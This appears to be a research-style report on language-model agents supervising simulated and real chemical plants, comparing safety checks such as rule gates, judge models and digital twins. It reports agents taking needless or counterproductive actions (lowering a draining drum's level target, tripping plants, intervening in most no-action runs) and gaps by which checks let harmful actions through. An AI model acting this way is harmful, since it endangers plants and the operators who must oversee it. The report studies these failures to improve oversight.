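In *OperAItor*, a study from November 2026, Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London had language models decide how to respond to upsets in a chemical plant. In 500 simulated upsets, an agent, a program built around a language model that can issue commands, tried to keep the plant running. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. Most of the capable agents cut that to between five and eight. But some commands made an upset worse, and the simulation paused the plant while the agents were deciding.

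### The plant

The simulated plant turns isopropanol, an alcohol, into acetone and hydrogen. A heated reactor receives about 6 tonnes of isopropanol an hour. The hydrogen leaves through a vent valve, and the remaining liquid goes to a distillation column. Acetone vapour rises to the top of the column, where a water-cooled condenser turns it back into liquid, which collects in a drum. One pump returns part of this liquid to the column as reflux, which the column needs to separate the mixture. Another pump sends the rest out as product, about 4 tonnes an hour.

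Eight automatic controllers hold the levels, temperatures and pressures, and each of the five pumps has a spare. The plant has 22 alarms and 11 protective functions, which act as the safety instrumented system. Six of these functions stop the plant, for example when the drum runs low or when the column's pressure rises from its normal 1.0 bar to 1.35.

The plant is hypothetical. Industry normally runs this reaction in the gas phase at much higher temperatures, and Vyas and Mercangöz chose the trip limits without a formal hazard study. They also had the protective functions read the true state of the simulated plant, so a faulty sensor can affect the controllers but not the protection. At a real site the protection can fail too, as the independent switch did at Buncefield.

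The study provides little evidence about alarm floods. If all 22 alarms sounded within ten minutes, the rate would be about twice the flood threshold, far below the peak at Toledo. A deadband on each alarm also prevents most chattering.

### From detection to action

The agent's first step is to detect that something is wrong. A statistical monitor learned from 3,040 samples of normal operation how 42 measurements and controller outputs move together. For each new set of readings, it calculates the nearest set that fits the normal pattern and adds up the squared differences:

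Q = Σ (reading − value expected from the pattern)²,

with every reading scaled so that no instrument dominates. If the reactor's pressure normally rises and falls with the vent flow, a high pressure with a low vent flow gives a large Q, even when neither reading is unusual on its own. A second statistic measures how far the readings have moved along the normal pattern. The monitor confirms a fault when either statistic exceeds its limit in three successive samples, taken half a minute apart. In four tests, it confirmed three faults within two minutes but took 8.5 minutes to confirm that a vent valve was gradually losing capacity.

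In the next step, diagnosis, either a set of rules or a language model compares the evidence with a catalogue of known faults and ranks the likely ones. At the first confirmation in each scenario, the rules ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano in 15 and its larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three ranked a true fault in their top three every time. In a scenario with two or three faults, finding one was enough to count as correct, so these scores do not measure how often the agent identified the whole combination.

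The agent then retrieves facts about the plant from a database of 680 items and 1,157 links between them. If a reflux pump has stopped, for example, the database supplies the name of the spare pump and the command that starts it. A planning step condenses the diagnosis and the retrieved facts into a short brief, and the language model proposes up to three commands with a justification. Software checks the proposal, and if it passes, the commands go to the plant.

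An agent may change the controllers' targets within fixed ranges, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, or request emergency cooling or an extra release of hydrogen. It may also do nothing, acknowledge alarms, or reset certain protective functions once conditions are normal again. It may not move valves directly, retune controllers, change a trip limit, or bypass a protective function. The protective functions can overrule any of its commands. A correct command may have no effect if the equipment it depends on is broken.

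### Five ways to check an action

In every run, software first rejected commands that were malformed or out of range. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of deciding whether a valid command should go ahead. The simplest was to send it without further checks.

Another check was to call the same language model a second time as a judge. The judge used the proposal and the evidence to evaluate whether the action addressed the suspected fault and moved the controls in the right direction. It did no calculation of its own, and a model that has misinterpreted a situation once may well do so again.

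The digital-twin check copied the plant's current state and simulated the next 30 minutes with and without the proposed action. It looked for an action that would return the plant to normal. If none of up to four proposals did, it could still choose the one that improved most on doing nothing, whereas the other checks sent no command after rejecting every proposal. This fallback mattered because, when the agent could decide repeatedly, the check accepted GPT-5 nano's first proposal as a full recovery in only 3 percent of decisions.

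The rule-based gates came from a framework that Vyas and Mercangöz had helped write with engineers at the company Refiant. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a correct diagnosis can still lead to an unacceptable action. For each command, the agent must submit a record of the evidence behind it, the hazard it addresses and the procedure steps already completed. Software checks the record against the plant's own data and the limits of the agent's authority. It rejects any command that fails a gate, however strong the rest of the record is. But the gates do not predict how the action will affect the plant.

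The last method added such a prediction to the gates. For each reading with an upper trip limit, the software calculates

margin = (limit − reading) ÷ (limit − normal value),

so the margin is 1 in normal running and 0 at the limit. It simulates 30 minutes and rejects an action that would cross a limit or reduce the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. Suppose the column's pressure is the reading closest to its limit, and it would peak at 1.14 bar if the agent did nothing. The margin would then be 0.21 ÷ 0.35 = 0.6. An action that let the pressure peak at 1.24 bar would leave a margin of 0.31, and the software would reject it.

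The twin in these tests ran the same equations as the simulated plant, started from its exact state and included every active fault. A real twin has to estimate the plant's state from imperfect instruments, and it can contain only the connections its designers knew about. A twin of the Toledo refinery might well have lacked the route by which naphtha flowed back to the fuel gas drum.

### Results in 20 scenarios

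Ten scenarios had one fault, seven had two and three had three. The first fault began ten minutes into each run. In the scenarios where the plant would trip without an agent, Vyas and Mercangöz kept the faults active until at least ten minutes after the time of that trip, then removed them. An agent could therefore succeed by keeping the plant running until the faults were removed, whereas a real leak or blocked valve lasts until someone repairs it.

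GPT-5 nano ran under two arrangements. In the first, it could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault persisted. In the second, it made one decision when the upset began and another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. The second arrangement also used the rules for diagnosis. Three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran only under the second arrangement. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

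| Model | No check | Second model call | Digital twin | Gates | Gates plus projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 18 | | | | |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Having an agent made far more difference than the choice of check. Much of the gain came from starting spare pumps, which rescued most of the scenarios with a stopped pump, including several with other faults. A fixed rule could also start a spare pump, but the study did not test a conventional program that did so. The study therefore shows that using agents is better than leaving these faults alone, but not that a plant needs a language model to handle them.

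Two configurations did worse with the judge. GPT-5 nano's stops rose from 9 to 11 and Llama's from 13 to 15. The judge approved some harmful proposals and rejected some that might have helped. But each configuration ran only once per scenario. If two equally good configurations differed in just two scenarios, both differences would favour the same one half the time by chance. Most of the gaps in the table are no larger than two scenarios.

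Llama's improvement with the gates is less likely to be due to chance. All six scenarios changed in the same direction, which would happen by chance about three times in 100. It is less clear that the gates helped by blocking bad actions, because without a check Llama sent no command in the four scenarios where a single pump stopped. With the gates, it started the spare within 2.5 minutes. Filling in the record may have guided the small model towards a usable command.

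In an earlier study, *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) ran each fault ten times on two smaller simulated plants. When a reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini found an acceptable response in four runs and failed in six, while GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten. From a single run, one could easily have concluded that GPT-4o-mini handled the fault well, or that it could never handle it.

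The ten scenarios with several faults give only limited evidence about rare combinations. Five of them were difficult for most configurations, but each of those five included a loss of condenser cooling or a drum leak, which were also difficult on their own. Combinations of other faults were mostly manageable. At Toledo, by contrast, the danger came from how several conditions interacted. All the simulated faults also came from a catalogue that the agents could consult. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a digital twin can test an action only against faults that someone has already modelled.

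### The leaking drum

In scenario S09, GPT-5 nano made the upset worse when it made repeated decisions without a check. The drum below the condenser began to leak at minute 10. Without an agent, the plant tripped at about minute 46. GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level target, and the plant tripped at about minute 23.

The normal flows explain most of the difference. Chemical engineers often measure flow in kilomoles, which count molecules; a kilomole of acetone weighs 58 kilograms. The drum normally receives about 153 kilomoles an hour, of which 80 return to the column as reflux and 73 leave as product. The leak takes 100. If the level controller closes the product valve completely, the drum's contents change by

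153 − 80 − 100 = −27 kilomoles an hour.

At that rate, the drum loses about 16 kilomoles in the 36 minutes between the start of the leak and the trip. If product keeps leaving at the normal rate, the drum loses 100 kilomoles an hour, and the same 16 are gone in less than ten minutes. By lowering the target, the agent made the controller draw off more product as the level fell than it otherwise would have. The plant lasted 13 minutes, between the two estimates. Both are rough because the reflux and the condensed vapour also change during an upset.

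The agent had acted on the right vessel, and its new target was within the permitted range. A person could make the same mistake by correcting the target and forgetting what the controller does to reach it. With the digital twin as a check, GPT-5 nano instead reduced the feed and raised the temperature target at the top of the column. The higher target reduced the reflux, and the drum kept enough liquid until the simulated leak ended.

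More background information did not reliably prevent such errors. In a follow-up test on six failed scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz gave the models descriptions of the control loops and an operating manual. In several trials, both GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini still proposed more reflux while the drum that supplied it was draining.

Agents can also cause a plant trip after the original fault is gone. In scenario S06, the hydrogen vent slowly lost capacity. Without a check, GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target, which upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The plant tripped at about minute 237 because the drum was nearly empty, although the vent had been working again for about 50 minutes.

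### When no permitted action is enough

Four scenarios included a loss of cooling in the condenser, which fell to a fifth of its normal effectiveness. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60 percent open, so opening it fully gives roughly

0.2 × (100 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.33,

or a third of the normal cooling, at the same temperatures. The column keeps producing vapour that the condenser cannot handle, so the pressure rises and too little liquid reaches the drum.

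In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a set of actions for these cases, one at a time, including feed cuts, spare pumps, emergency cooling and new temperature targets. None kept the plant within its limits, so the correct response was to escalate. The analysis did not test combinations of actions, which might have worked.

The *ADMITBench* framework allows an agent's authority to shrink during an upset, but the agent cannot expand it by requesting more. The framework also counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions, so an agent can pass the evaluation by handing over a problem it has no authority or means to solve. In the 500 live runs, however, the agents had no command for calling a person. When the gates or the judge rejected every proposal, the software sent nothing and the plant kept running. In a real control room, a board operator could wrongly take that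 silence to mean the agent had the upset under control.

### What the paused clock hides

The simulation paused for each decision, so an agent that took seven minutes faced the same plant conditions as one that took eight seconds. In a real plant, the upset continues while the software works.

A stopped reflux pump leaves the least time to respond, tripping the plant in 6.9 minutes (414 seconds). In a separate test, the statistical monitor took about two minutes to confirm this fault, although an alarm could start the event-driven agents sooner. The table shows how much of the 6.9 minutes would remain after an average decision.

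| Event-driven configuration | Average decision | Left if the agent starts at once | Left if detection takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, no check | 8 s | 6.8 min | 4.8 min |
| GPT-5 nano, gates | 28 s | 6.4 min | 4.4 min |
| GPT-5 nano, digital twin | 118 s | 4.9 min | 2.9 min |
| Qwen3 8B, gates plus projection | 398 s | 16 s | Too late |
| Mistral 7B, digital twin | 405 s | 9 s | Too late |

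Even the nine-second average in the last row would probably be too slow, because the spare pump needs time to restore the flow. Some decisions also took longer than the averages shown. The plant stops in the earlier table therefore make the slow configurations look better than they would be in real time.

Half of the 18 scenarios that trip the plant without an agent do so within 15 minutes of the first fault, including all three triple-fault scenarios. The agents' calculation time is less of a disadvantage when faults develop slowly. A degraded vent, for example, takes almost three hours to trip the plant, so a few minutes of calculation hardly matter.

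Faster computers would shorten decision times considerably. For GPT-5 nano with the digital twin, the simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions, so a faster plant model would remove most of the delay. The open models ran on a local graphics card, where one call could take nearly two minutes.

Delay also leaves less time for the board operator who has to take over. The plant trips about 13 minutes after it loses condenser cooling, and the monitor needs 1.5 minutes to confirm the loss. If an agent then takes 405 seconds to escalate, the operator has five minutes left, compared with eleven if it takes 28 seconds. An agent could avoid most of this loss of time by alerting the operator once the fault is confirmed and working on its own answer in the meantime. Experiments with people are needed to determine whether the operator could use those minutes well.

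### Stronger models on another plant

The four models in these runs are far behind the best available in late 2026. Khalid Alhazmi of SABIC, a Saudi chemical company, tested stronger ones in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*. He used the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant others have used to test alarm classifiers, and added a three-minute delay to every action. The delay matters less here than at the Imperial plant because the upsets develop over hours.

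The models could change nine targets, switch on advanced controllers that engineers had prepared, run four approved procedures, or shut the plant down in an orderly way. A digital twin simulated each change of target or controller for six hours before the change took effect. Each configuration ran 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise each time. In five of those scenarios, the basic controllers were sufficient, so the right decision was to do nothing.

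| Supervisor | Trips in 39 runs | Acted needlessly, of 15 runs | Final diagnosis right | Average product (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 15 | 0 | | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | | 1,123 |
| Script with nine rules | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
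| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The language models tripped the plant in only three of 156 runs, but full conventional control never tripped it, never interfered needlessly and made more product than the models did. A script of nine simple alarm rules also avoided every trip. The models' clear advantage over the script was in diagnosis, but Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort named the right cause at its first attempt in only 10 of 39 runs, and it later abandoned some correct answers.

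The most common fault was needless action. In 40 of the 60 runs that called for no action, the model intervened, although it had been told to show restraint and had an exact forecast of the next six hours. Most of these interventions did little harm, but in one run GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once while the reactor pressure was still near normal. Its five actions in less than six hours drained a downstream vessel until the plant tripped. Smaller models show a similar tendency. In the earlier study by Vyas and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini always switched on the pumps and valves that the recovery required, but it often switched on others as well.

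The digital twin did not prevent any of the three trips. It tested each action separately and only six hours ahead, so it missed the damage that built up over a longer time from sequences of individually acceptable actions. When Alhazmi removed this check, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort still avoided every trip.

The way the software presented plant data also affected the results. At first, the plant summary listed the target for product quality next to the measured value, and the model had to compare them itself. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 took no action while the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference as a separate line, the model corrected the deviation in every run. After Milford Haven, HSE similarly called for displays to show mass balances.

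Blocking the agent unless the forecast shows a problem can prevent needless action. When Alhazmi added a cautious rule of this kind in a small trial on four scenarios, the share of time that the agent managed without handing over to an operator fell from 100 percent to about 41 percent. Such a rule makes the agent safer to leave alone but can leave operators with most of the work. If they receive mainly the difficult periods, they also get less practice on the easy ones.

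### A distillation column and nuclear simulators

A language model's performance depends as much on its task as on its strength. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. He compared it with model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly calculates the best next moves from a mathematical model. When the column had to reach new targets away from its usual conditions, the agent's accumulated error was at most about a third of the conventional controller's. When a disturbance hit a column that was already on target, which is closer to what a board operator faces in an upset, the agent's error was about ten times the conventional controller's.

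Rosenthal also simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and blocked those that would break any of nine limits. This check intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the column's normal purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so even good operation could count as a violation. Under some conditions, the agent also stopped steering toward the required purity. The check kept the resulting error small but did not make the agent return to the target. Adding one line to the agent's instructions did, and reduced the failures from six runs in ten to none.

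Work on nuclear simulators is at an earlier stage. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks first whether the equipment for a step is available and then whether the step is safe. Fixed rules handle clear limits, and a language model judges the rest. If a step fails a check, another part of the system replaces it or adds preparatory steps. The paper demonstrates this in three scenarios, one for each outcome. These show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would reach the right decision.

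Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, focused on recording what the agent does. Their agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chooses among the actions that a written procedure allows at each step. The software logs every accepted and rejected action, along with the state of the simulated plant. The log includes the model's stated reasons, but the researchers do not treat those as a true account of how it reached its choice. An operator who takes over could use the log to see what the agent has already changed, if the log is short enough to read during an upset. *NuHF Claw* (2026) leaves decisions to the operator and limits its agent's recommendations according to an estimate of the operator's mental state.

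In one test on physical equipment rather than a simulation, described in *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to a small water-driven generator. The model answered 455 requests in a row over 53.6 minutes, about one every seven seconds, and kept the output an average of 0.41 milliwatts from its target. That pace would suit many supervisory tasks in a process plant, but following a target on a small generator is much easier than recovering from a fault.

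## AI control-room systems in working plants

Several AI monitors already run in working plants, mostly with less freedom than the language-model agents had in simulations. Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, makes the broadest claims. In 2025 it tried an AI system in live production at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and in June 2026 it launched the system as Experion Cognition. Other suppliers' software has narrower jobs. A program from the Japanese company Yokogawa controls a distillation column, Emerson's software summarises alarms, and an assistant from GE Vernova, which builds gas turbines, helps engineers work out why a power plant shut down.

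| System | Where | What it may do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell Experion Cognition | Borouge, Ruwais | Recommend and act | Trial complete; Honeywell planned to start sales between July and September |
| Honeywell Experion Operations Assistant | Chevron and TotalEnergies | Warn and advise | Released in April |
| Yokogawa's column controller | ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi, Japan | Act on one column | Routine use |
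| Emerson Ovation Alarm Insight Agent | No site named | Summarise and advise | On sale |
| GE Vernova's assistant | Two gas power plants | Answer questions | In use |

### The trial at Ruwais

Borouge and Honeywell announced their trial in June 2025. According to Honeywell IAC's *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025), they aimed to create the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale operation. Two months later, Borouge (2025) announced a project with Yokogawa at the same complex and described it in almost the same words. Only the Honeywell trial seems to have led to a published result.

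That result came in January 2026. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the trial indicated "the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 percent, cut downtime by 20 percent and lower operating costs by up to 15 percent. These figures are projections, and the announcement contains no before-and-after comparison. It also doesn't define efficiency, which could mean output per worker, per tonne of feed or per unit of energy.

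The trial could hardly have measured a 20 percent cut in downtime. Suppose a unit has five unplanned stops a year and the AI prevents one of them. Over *n* years the expected difference is *n* stops. But if stops occur at random, the difference between two periods of *n* years typically varies by

√(5n + 4n) = 3√n.

*n* must be at least 36 for the expected difference to be twice that variation. One unit would therefore need 36 years of records with the AI and 36 without it. A complex with a dozen such units would still need three years of each, but the trial's result came only about six months after the trial was announced.

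Production records from 2026 will probably be of little use in judging the software's effect on downtime, because damage from the Iranian attacks would obscure it. MEED's *Borouge restores Ruwais complex after Iranian attacks* (2026) reported the restoration in August. In November, Borouge International, the group that now owns the complex, set a target of $100 million in value from AI by 2027, according to TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026). That target covers AI and digital projects across the group, so it can't be used to judge the control room.

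### What Experion Cognition decides for itself

Honeywell (2026) says Experion Cognition makes both recommendations and "automated decisions". In a talk covered in Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Colin Hams, who manages the product, said the software runs on separate computers beside the basic control system, without an internet connection, and divides the work among three programs. One looks for faulty sensors, including those whose readings have frozen or drifted but remain within their alarm limits. Another uses machine learning on past data to find unusual patterns across connected equipment. The third applies fixed rules.

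Engineers prepare the responses in advance, using a small language model to turn the plant's written procedures into automated instructions. Where no procedure exists, engineers answer the model's questions about what they would do. The plant's experts check every response before operators can use it, because AI, as Hams said, "can be flawed".

So no language model generates new actions during an upset, as the agents in the *OperAItor* simulations did. But experts can check only responses to situations that someone has anticipated, which is also the weakness of state-based alarm suppression. The machine-learning program might well detect a rare combination of faults for which the plant has no approved response. Honeywell has not explained what the system does then, or how soon it calls the operator.

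The one automatic action Hams described is replacing a faulty sensor's value with a calculated one. Suppose the level sensor on a drum freezes at 50 percent. The controller would then leave the outlet valve alone however high the level rose, so a level calculated from the flows in and out would be a clear improvement. It would still depend on the flow meters. If the drum's measured span holds ten minutes of flow and the feed meter reads 2 percent low, the controller keeps the calculated level at 50 percent while the true level rises by

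2% ÷ 10 minutes = 0.2 percentage points a minute.

The true level passes 75 percent after about two hours and goes off the scale after about four. If the high-level alarm uses the calculated value too, it never sounds. A safety instrumented system with its own sensor would still stop the feed, but not every drum has one.

A reading can also look wrong because something is wrong with the plant. At Toledo, the mismatch between the fuel gas drum's two level instruments was a clue that the drum held naphtha. Software that treated the lower reading as a sensor fault and replaced it would have removed that clue. Klymenko's tests showed that telling sensor faults from process faults is difficult even in simulation.

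It is less clear how much of this a person has to approve. Graeme Laycock, who leads Honeywell's user experience work, said the software makes changes the user has approved, and that operators can pause it and review its plan. Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026) quotes him as saying "the operator is still in control". Hams, however, described the sensor replacement as an autonomous, closed-loop action, which normally means that nobody has to approve each change. Both accounts could be right if plants choose which kinds of response need approval.

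For Ruwais, the companies' announcements do not disclose:

- which units the system controlled
- which decisions it made without approval
- which valves or targets it could change, and how far
- how many operators were on duty, and whether they could take over at once

"Autonomous" could mean that the AI ran a unit for a whole shift or that it corrected a few sensor readings while an operator watched.

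### Five to ten minutes of warning

The one measured result in Honeywell's launch announcement is that, in several pilots, the software predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes in advance. This figure probably does not come from Ruwais, because Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gave the same figure two months before the announcement, for pilots of the Operations Assistant at Chevron and TotalEnergies. That assistant, now part of Experion Cognition, only advises operators.

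Such a warning could be valuable when a fault develops slowly. In the drum with the partly blocked outlet, another five or ten minutes would help the operator considerably. But if the outlet suddenly closes completely, the alarm sounds within two and a half minutes, so no software could detect the fault from the drum's readings five minutes before the alarm. The pilots therefore probably caught mostly slow problems, such as the steam disturbances that TotalEnergies uses the software to anticipate, according to Control Global.

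The average also leaves out every incident the software failed to predict. When an operator acts on a warning and no alarm follows, the records cannot show whether the warning prevented an alarm or was false. A plant could find out by recording the predictions for a few months without showing them to operators.

False warnings could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a unit has ten serious incidents a month, the software predicts eight of them, and it makes a new judgement every minute, or 43,200 times in 30 days. If it raises a false warning in only one minute out of a thousand, it produces about 43 false warnings, and the share of correct ones is

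8 ÷ (8 + 43) ≈ 16%.

Operators would soon learn to ignore a system like that. In September 2026, the Texas company ControlRooms launched competing agents that also look for trouble before alarms sound. It advertises them as "cutting through false positives", according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*.

### Figures needed to judge safety

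An outside engineer would need at least the following figures to judge whether a system like the one at Ruwais is safe. Honeywell and Borouge included none of them in their announcements of the trial.

| Figure | How a plant could obtain it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events | Compare the log of trips and incidents with the AI's warnings | Average warning times leave them out |
| False warnings | Record predictions without showing them to operators | Operators stop reading a system that is often wrong |
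| Wrong actions | Have engineers review each automatic change | A replaced reading can hide a fault |
| Behaviour in floods | Report flood periods separately | Quiet days dominate any average |
| Escalations | Count the calls to operators and log the time left at each | A late call may be useless |

The number of escalations is of little use without the number of missed events, because an AI that rarely calls anyone may be handling problems well or failing to notice them.

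Behaviour in floods is the hardest of these to measure in a short trial. If a serious upset occurs on average once in two years, the chance that six months will include at least one is

1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%.

A plant could replay past alarm floods through the software instead. This would test the software's diagnoses, but it wouldn't show how its actions would have changed the plant.

### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

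ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, gave AI a much narrower job. Yokogawa's software controlled a distillation column by itself for 35 days in 2022, and ENEOS Materials later adopted it. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the Yokkaichi plant still uses it on equipment that had been difficult to automate, and the software saves energy while maintaining product quality.

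The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and learns which actions earn the most over time. In simplified form, it estimates

value of an action = score now + discount × best value in the next state,

where the discount is a number slightly below 1. For a column, the score might reward purity and a steady level and subtract something for steam. Using more steam then costs points at once but may earn more later, when the product is purer.

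This system takes actions itself, but its job is small enough that operators can check it by watching a few readings. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a deployment of the same algorithm in which every batch met its specification despite changes in the feed and the outside temperature. It also reports that control room staff had a lighter workload and could spend more time on supervision.

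Even if nothing went wrong in the 35-day trial at ENEOS, the trial alone could show only that failures probably happened less than once every 12 days (35 ÷ 3, by the rule used earlier for FirstEnergy's alarm software). The years of routine use since then are much stronger evidence, but they consist mainly of normal running. Controlling a column well is also a different task from working out why several units are failing at once.

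### Emerson's summaries beside the alarm list

According to Emerson, its Alarm Insight Agent adds related alarms and the state of any automatic sequence to each alarm, and suggests what to check first. In a flood, it produces a short summary that highlights the likely cause. It leaves all action to people. It also leaves the normal alarm list unchanged, so if the summary misses a second fault, that fault's alarm is still on the screen.

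Keeping the full list is a sensible precaution, but few operators would have time to read it during an alarm flood like Toledo's. Emerson's product description gives no figures on how often the summary gives the right cause.

The software also finds chattering, stale and duplicate alarms and proposes changes for engineers to review. This may be its safest use, because engineers can spend days checking a proposal for mistakes, while an operator has only minutes to check a summary.

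Emerson does have a result from a working refinery for a different product, DeltaV AgileOps. Rompetrol Rafinare in Romania used it to cut alarm volumes by more than 95 percent, according to Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026). That is a large improvement, but a lower total is weak evidence of smaller floods. If a console received 20,000 alarms a month, 700 of them in a single flood, removing 19,000 repeated alarms from the quiet days would cut the total by 95 percent without changing the flood.

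### An assistant that traces trips

GE Vernova's assistant works at two air-gapped gas power plants, whose control networks have no connection to the internet. It can read alarms and past measurements but cannot change anything in the control system. When a turbine trips, an engineer normally traces the cause backwards through thousands of small blocks of control logic, which can take hours. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes how the assistant does this tracing.

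The assistant is designed to use the language model as little as possible. Ordinary software builds a map of the control logic from a file that the engineering tool exports. For one plant with seven controllers, the map has 221,406 points and 402,240 links. When someone asks what could have caused a trip, either simple rules or the model chooses one of eight kinds of search. Fixed code then runs the search, and the model explains the result. If none of the eight fits, the assistant declines to answer. If a name could refer to several components, it asks which one the user means.

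In an earlier version, the model planned each search itself, and it sometimes answered without looking anything up. Fu and Gabriel compared the two versions on 40 questions, each asked three times. The fixed searches raised the average correctness score from 85 to 94 percent, and 95 percent of the answers arrived within 12.7 seconds instead of 108.6. Another language model graded the answers, and all the questions concerned the logic around one alarm, so the scores are more useful for comparing the versions than for predicting accuracy in a working plant.

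Another abandoned version read the control logic from images of a 6,979-page printout. Results from single pages looked plausible, but only about half of the connections it extracted from the whole document were right. It copied 75 percent of the equations exactly on a sample of 100 pages, but only 36 percent on the full document. Results from a pilot on one part of a refinery could be similarly misleading about how well a system would work across the whole plant.

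Fu and Gabriel also replayed an actual trip from October 2025, in which a valve that releases air from the turbine's compressor failed to move. The assistant traced the trip signal to the condition

(A or D) and (not B) and C,

where A means that the valve's position differs from its command, and D keeps the signal on once it has started. The logic shows only what could have caused the trip. To find out what did, a separate program checked the recorded data and found that the command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97.

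The model's written explanation seems to mislabel C, a signal called L14HT, as a high-temperature condition. L14HT is probably a speed signal, because 14 stands for an underspeed device in the standard numbering of power-plant devices, and the model labeled the similarly named L14HS as a speed signal. This doesn't affect the traced logic, but an engineer who trusted the explanation might look for overheating. Fu and Gabriel acknowledge that the wording can contain errors even when the retrieved evidence is sound.

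Tracing needs no earlier example, which gives it an advantage over matching past floods when a combination is rare. But each trace goes back at most five signals, and the software flags any result that this limit cuts short. The map also covers only control logic, not pipework, so it would miss a backflow like the one at Toledo.

The two plants cannot send usage data to GE Vernova, so Fu and Gabriel have not measured whether the assistant saves time. Its main users are people investigating a trip afterwards, when they no longer have to keep up with an alarm flood.

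### Wider duties and less experienced operators

Honeywell presents Experion Cognition partly as an answer to a shortage of skilled staff. In its launch announcement, the company says the system can increase "the operator's scope of responsibilities" and help less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Jason Urso, a chief technology officer at Honeywell, compared it to having a colleague with 30 years' experience in the room. Hams said at the same conference that about 40 percent of the industrial workforce will retire within a decade, and that people can actively watch only three to five things during an abnormal event.

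Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, said in November 2026 that facilities such as refineries run themselves "maybe 95%" of the way, and that the people who handle the exceptions can no longer keep up (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). In April he had predicted systems that would be "more augmented and less autonomous". That prediction is more modest than the autonomous control rooms described in the launch announcement, and closer to what Honeywell has described in detail.

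If operators already struggle with the exceptions, a plant that gives each of them more equipment to watch is relying on the AI to handle most of those exceptions. Suppose one operator takes over two consoles, and a power dip sends 50 alarms to each in ten minutes, roughly Toledo's average. If the AI handles 80 percent of them, the operator has 20 left, fewer than the 50 that an operator with one console and no AI would face. If the AI does not recognise the upset, the operator has all 100, twice what one console would have sent.

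Relying on less experienced staff weakens another safeguard, the operator's review of the AI's plans. Operators need enough judgement to reject a bad plan, but they may get little practice in handling upsets without the AI. The experts who check the prepared responses also probably include many of the people who will soon retire, yet someone will have to check new responses whenever the plant changes. To test Honeywell's claims, researchers would have to give novices and veterans the same upsets with and without the AI, including some in which its advice is wrong.

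## Simulator studies of operators working with AI support

Suppliers say AI monitors will help less experienced operators handle upsets like veterans. Researchers at Politecnico di Torino in Italy and Technological University Dublin tested part of this claim by having 92 people, mostly students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Advice from an AI made them much faster in two fairly simple upsets but brought no clear benefit in a harder one with an alarm flood.

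### Four control rooms and three upsets

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 alarms. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. After a five-minute video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each person handled three upsets of 15 to 18 minutes, always in the same order.

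The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23, and each group had one change from the group before.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
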